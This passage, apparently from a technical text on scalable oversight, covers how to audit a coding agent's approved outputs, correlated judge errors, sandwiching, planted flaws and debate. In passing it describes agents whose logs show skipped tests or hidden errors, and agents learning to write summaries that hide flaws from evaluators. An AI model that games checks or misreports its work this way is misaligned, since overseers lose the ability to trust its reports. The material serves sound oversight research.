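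Suppose a team draws 100 outputs of the coding agent at random from those its evaluators approved. The numbers are invented.

1. The evaluator who approved each output looks at it again, now with the full log and the code. The evaluators withdraw 11 approvals, mostly because the log shows skipped tests or hidden errors.
2. An expert examines the other 89 with the same log and finds serious flaws in 7, such as the vulnerability in run A.
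3. Three experts take the remaining 82. They first settle the facts about each output, then each says whether it is better than another run on the same task. They disagree about 20.

The 11 withdrawals point to missing information, and the 7 expert findings point to missing skill. The experts agree about what the code does, so the 20 disagreements are about values and don't count as mistaken approvals.

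Of the 100 approvals, 18 were mistaken. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 27% for the overall error rate, 6% to 19% for errors from missing information, and 3% to 14% for errors from missing skill. With only 100 outputs, the team can't be sure which problem is bigger, but it could be if it found 110 and 70 cases in 1,000 outputs.

Some evaluators would change their minds on a second look even without new information. The team can measure this by showing some of them the original summary again. If they withdraw 3 approvals in 100, only about 8 of the 11 withdrawals are due to the log. The expert findings are also ambiguous, because finding some of those flaws may require both expertise and the full log. Giving another expert only the summary would show how many of those flaws an expert can find without the log.

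Experts can reject good work too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to account for this when it asked software maintainers to review code that had already passed automatic tests. Four developers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. LeadDev reports that the researchers mixed human-written patches known to be good into the blind review. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests, even after adjustment for noise in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents. A maintainer's refusal can also reflect taste, so an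 audit should record the reason for each refusal.

If the experts in the hypothetical audit reject 5% of known good outputs, some of the 18 are false alarms. Even if the experts catch every real flaw, the estimate falls to about 14. The team can avoid this problem by asking the experts to demonstrate the flaw each time they reject an output, such as by providing an input that triggers the vulnerability.

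The 18% is the share of approved outputs that are flawed, whereas the false-approval rate used earlier for proofs was the share of flawed work that evaluators approve. To find that rate, the team must also audit rejected outputs. Suppose evaluators approve 700 of 1,000 outputs, and 60% of the 300 they reject are flawed. Then they approved 126 flawed outputs and rejected 180, so they approve 41% of flawed work.

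The team should also look for what the mistaken approvals have in common. Suppose 40 of the 100 approved outputs had long summaries, and these included 13 of the 18 mistakes. The mistake rate would be 33% for long summaries and 8% for short ones. Evaluators may miss flaws when the summary is long, or the agent may write long summaries for harder tasks, where mistakes are more likely anyway. To separate these explanations, the team can attach long and short summaries to the same code.

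### Errors that everyone shares

Even if every rejection is justified, 18% is a lower bound, because it leaves out the flaws the experts missed. The 95% interval doesn't account for those flaws either, because it covers only sampling error.

Asking more experts helps less than it seems to if they tend to make the same mistakes. If k judges have equally reliable verdicts and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they carry about as much information as

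k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten language models used as judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if they ignored the shared errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a higher correlation, 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Anyone using agreement to gauge accuracy would have trusted those verdicts most.

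These figures are for language models, but people who learned from the same textbooks and use the same checklist can also overlook the same vulnerability. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, three security experts would be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. For a coding agent, these could be programs with flaws that real attacks exposed.

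### Auditing again after training

The audit covers the outputs of one policy, and training changes the policy. Suppose training teaches the agent to write long summaries, which then accompany 80% of approved outputs instead of 40%. If the mistake rates for long and short summaries do not change, the overall rate rises from 18% to about 28%, even though the evaluators are no less careful. The rate for long summaries may also rise if the agent learns which flaws they hide best.

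Lang and Forré describe two shifts between fitting a return function and using it. First, the function is fitted to what evaluators saw but must score full trajectories. Second, training produces trajectories unlike those in the original data. A reward model can therefore look accurate before training and still lead to a poor policy. The team should repeat the audit on fresh outputs after each substantial round of training.

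### Sandwiching: non-experts scored against experts

An audit finds errors in an existing scheme. To test whether a workaround would remove them, researchers use sandwiching experiments, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model's ability falls between that of non-experts, who can't do the task or check it alone, and that of experts, who can. The non-experts supervise the model using the method under test, and the experts, who take no part in the supervision, score the result. Bowman and colleagues describe this as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying to get good work out of the model, and in the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and start again.

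The team can use the audited outputs for such an experiment, but it needs new evaluators because the original ones approved all 100 outputs, including the 18 flawed ones. Suppose new evaluators working alone catch 4 of the flaws and a group with an AI critic catches 13. The critic then closes 9/14, or 64%, of the gap between unaided evaluators and the experts. The team must also count how many of the 82 sound outputs each group rejects, since a critic that made people suspicious of everything would also increase the number of flaws caught.

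*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used this design for planning websites. A user starts with a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform. The AI system breaks the plan into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care", and the system uses each answer to revise the remaining questions. The score is the share of the user's requirements that the final document meets.

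On 37 test cases, GPT-5 scored 0.503 with ordinary conversation and 0.670 with the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 0.359 to 0.554, the 54% improvement that the paper highlights. But Gemini's coding tool scored 0.464 without asking the user anything, and the method's score was 19% higher than that.

Language models replaced most of the people in this experiment. One simulated the non-expert, and the researchers checked its behaviour against real users. Another did most of the expert's scoring, which is risky. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. The simulated users also had a complete list of requirements from the start, so the experiment could not test what happens when people form their preferences during the conversation.

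In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, real people did the rating, and high-quality human labels served as the answer key. Sandwiching of either kind works only where someone can supply a reliable answer, so it can't directly show how a method performs on work that no expert can judge.

### Planted flaws

A team can insert a flaw into sound work so that it knows the right answer without having to find experts who do. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the researchers reversed the effect of one factor, such as age, in each of eight models that predict patient outcomes. A language model then searched for problems using only queries to the models. It found seven of these eight flaws in all three attempts and never found the eighth, which changed the affected predictions least. The researchers set the rules for judging success before training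 any of the models.

Scoring rules matter because a reviewer who complains about everything will catch every planted flaw. *EngTrace* (2025) planted one defect in each of 120 sound engineering solutions and showed judges the defective and sound versions of the same step separately. A judge got credit only for flagging the defective version and not the sound one. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests reviews of research designs, requires the reviewer to name the altered element and explain how it changed and why the change is a flaw.

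The result of testing an evaluation scheme with planted flaws depends heavily on which flaws a team plants. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) used textbook bugs in one experiment and code that was wrong only by the conventions of its field in another. One program in the second experiment scheduled aircraft maintenance only after both the flight hours and the number of flights had passed their limits, when either should have been enough. AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of such convention-based bugs, depending on the model and on how much the code revealed the convention.

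All four studies tested AI reviewers, but the same controls work for people. If the team in the invented audit plants 20 flaws and its evaluators and experts together find 15, they detect about 75%. At that rate, the 18 mistaken approvals they found suggest a true total of 24. Even that may be too low, because training favours flaws that evaluators tend to miss, so the real flaws may be harder to find than the ones the team chose to plant.

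### Simulated evaluators

A designer can also replace the evaluator with a formula or a language model. Lang and Forré propose interpreting feedback with a belief model, an explicit account of the evaluator's features and feature beliefs that lets the designer allow for the evaluator's mistakes when inferring values. They recommend testing the idea on synthetic people whose features and beliefs the researcher has chosen. In a small environment, the researcher can calculate the ambiguity in advance and check whether the learning method behaves as predicted. For instance, a designer could simulate an evaluator who has the weights from the first table, including −5 for a vulnerability, but never notices vulnerabilities. If a method appeared to recover the −5 from this evaluator's choices, the value must have come from something else, perhaps an assumption built into the method. The simulation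 can't show whether real evaluators behave like the simulated one.

Language models make more lifelike evaluators, but they may respond differently from people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared the two. Their judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the topic. They gave language models the same kinds of beliefs through written instructions.

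| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given beliefs | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given beliefs | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no instructions | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The changes were statistically significant for people and for Gemini, but not for Claude. A team that simulated its evaluators with Claude would have concluded that debate was useless, while one that used Gemini would have got roughly the human result. Without instructions, Claude could already answer most of the questions, so it was a poor substitute for a non-expert. Simulated evaluators are useful for discarding methods that fail even under favourable assumptions, but a team should test the remaining methods in a small trial with people before relying on them.

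### Three workarounds in one framework

In Appendix E of their paper, Lang and Forré express amplified oversight, easy-to-hard generalisation and weak-to-strong generalisation in the same notation. They imagine a very capable model that turns each trajectory ξ into a list of internal numbers, λ̂(ξ), and assume that a fixed linear formula could translate these numbers into the evaluator's features, λ(ξ). The designer fits weights on the internal numbers to reproduce the evaluator's scores, then uses those weights to score new trajectories.

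Each of the three approaches treats the evaluator's beliefs as correct. They differ in when that is true:

- **Amplified oversight** tries to make it true everywhere. If assistance lets the evaluator understand every trajectory, then ε = λ, the scores equal the true returns, and no ambiguity remains.
- **Easy-to-hard generalisation** makes it true for a chosen set of trajectories. The ambiguity disappears only if the internal numbers of every other trajectory are a weighted sum of those in the set.
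- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** uses feedback for which it is false, as ordinary RLHF does. Taken at face value, the scores lead to the observation return function G_O. The hope is that the strong model's existing knowledge steers training towards G instead.

The condition for easy cases is hard to meet. If the internal numbers vary in 4,000 independent directions, the designer needs at least 4,000 scored examples, unless they know something else about the weights.

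Lang and Forré call these summaries coarse, and real systems may not satisfy the linear translation assumption. A designer can still use the framework to identify what to check: whether assisted evaluators are right, whether the easy cases cover the relevant features, or whether the strong model departs from its labels in the right places. A belief model describes the evaluator's mistakes explicitly, so the evaluator doesn't need to be right. But the evaluator must sometimes believe that each bad feature that can occur is present, or the feedback will contain no information about that feature's weight.

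### The workarounds compared

| Workaround | Obstacle | What must be true | Sign of failure | Main cost | Strongest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller logs | Missing information | The agent can't alter the log, and evaluators read it | Experts find logged events that evaluators overlooked | Reading time | Depth lines stopped a simulated robot from faking its grasp |
| Feedback after the outcome | Missing information | The flaw shows up in time | Complaints arrive after good ratings | Waiting, or building a simulator | Hindsight raised customers' true utility in simulations and a user study |
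| AI evidence and critiques | Missing skill | People can check what the AI points out | People follow the AI when it is wrong | A second model and more checking | Jain and colleagues: people and AI together 91.3%, AI alone 87.7% |
| Debate | Missing skill | Lies are harder to defend than the truth | The more fluent side wins | Reading several rounds | Carro and colleagues: people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% |
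| Easy-to-hard | Missing skill | Easy verdicts are right and cover every feature | Planted flaws pass in hard cases only | Choosing and checking easy cases | A judge trained on easy mathematics improved voting on hard problems |
| Weak-to-strong | Missing skill | The model knows better, and label errors have no pattern it can copy | The model repeats the evaluators' errors | Cheap labels, plus trusted ones for checking | About half the gap recovered on language tasks, but only 10% on preferences |
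| Mechanical checks | Missing skill, for testable facts | The specification matches the aim | Experts refuse work that passes | Writing the specification | Lean rules out gaps in a formal proof |
| Comparisons | Unstated weights | People know the facts and have stable preferences | The same person reverses an answer | Many pairs | A simulated robot learned a backflip from an hour of feedback |
| Belief model | Missing information or skill | The designer can describe the evaluator's beliefs | It mispredicts ratings of planted flaws | Finding out what evaluators believe | Simulations restored the best policy in three of four cases |

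The costs are hard to compare because few studies report them. Jain and colleagues do report working speeds, and found that unaided people rated 25.2 sentences an hour across the full set, while people with search results and quotations rated 14.8 an hour on a harder part of it. The harder sentences probably explain much of the difference, because ten groups with various kinds of help or none averaged 14.2 an hour on that same part.

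### Choosing for the coding agent

In the invented audit, evaluators caught 11 of the 18 mistaken approvals when they saw the full log. The team should therefore start by having the operating system record every command and showing evaluators the log. Evaluators would not have time to read several thousand lines, so a simple program should first extract skipped tests, discarded error messages and deleted files. Evaluators can open the rest when something looks odd.

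Fuller logs won't help with the 7 flaws that only experts found. For those, the team can run security tests and, once evaluators have recorded their own verdicts, have a critic quote suspicious lines. Experts should label a random share of the outputs, and a larger share of those that handle users' data. Tests should decide whether an output is eligible for approval but not supply the whole reward, because the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the code that passed.

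The team should use comparisons for the 20 disagreements. Once tests and experts have established the facts, the team can ask people to choose between fast code and simple code, and keep each person's answers separate. If people have firm and opposite preferences, the company has to decide whose preference the agent should follow, or let users choose.

Several of these methods support one another. For example, a critic can quote the log. Lang and Forré suggest combining easy-to-hard generalisation with a belief model by training only on cases where that model describes the evaluator's beliefs correctly. These should include all the cases the evaluator judges correctly and some that the evaluator misjudges predictably.

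Other combinations conflict. Suppose a team uses a belief model in which evaluators never notice vulnerabilities, and then gives the evaluators a critic. An evaluator who learns about the vulnerability in run A scores the run 0 instead of 5. Under the belief model, the vulnerability can't explain the drop. If the weight of 3 for fixing the bug is taken as known, speed has to explain it. Solving 3 + 2 × speed = 0 gives speed a weight of −1.5, when its true weight is 1. The team would have to refit the belief model whenever the assistance changed.

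Weak-to-strong training can conflict with a belief model as well. If the strong model has already corrected some of the labels, the belief model will correct the same errors a second time. A strong model may also override the tastes recorded in the comparisons.

Expert labels can be used for training or auditing, but no label should be used for both. If the agent trains on the audited outputs, it may learn to avoid the flaws found there but not similar ones, and the next check on the same examples will make it look better than it is. The team should keep a fresh random sample out of training for each audit. If experts still find flaws like the one in run A in code approved with the critic's help, an expert should read any code that handles user input before ordinary evaluators approve it.
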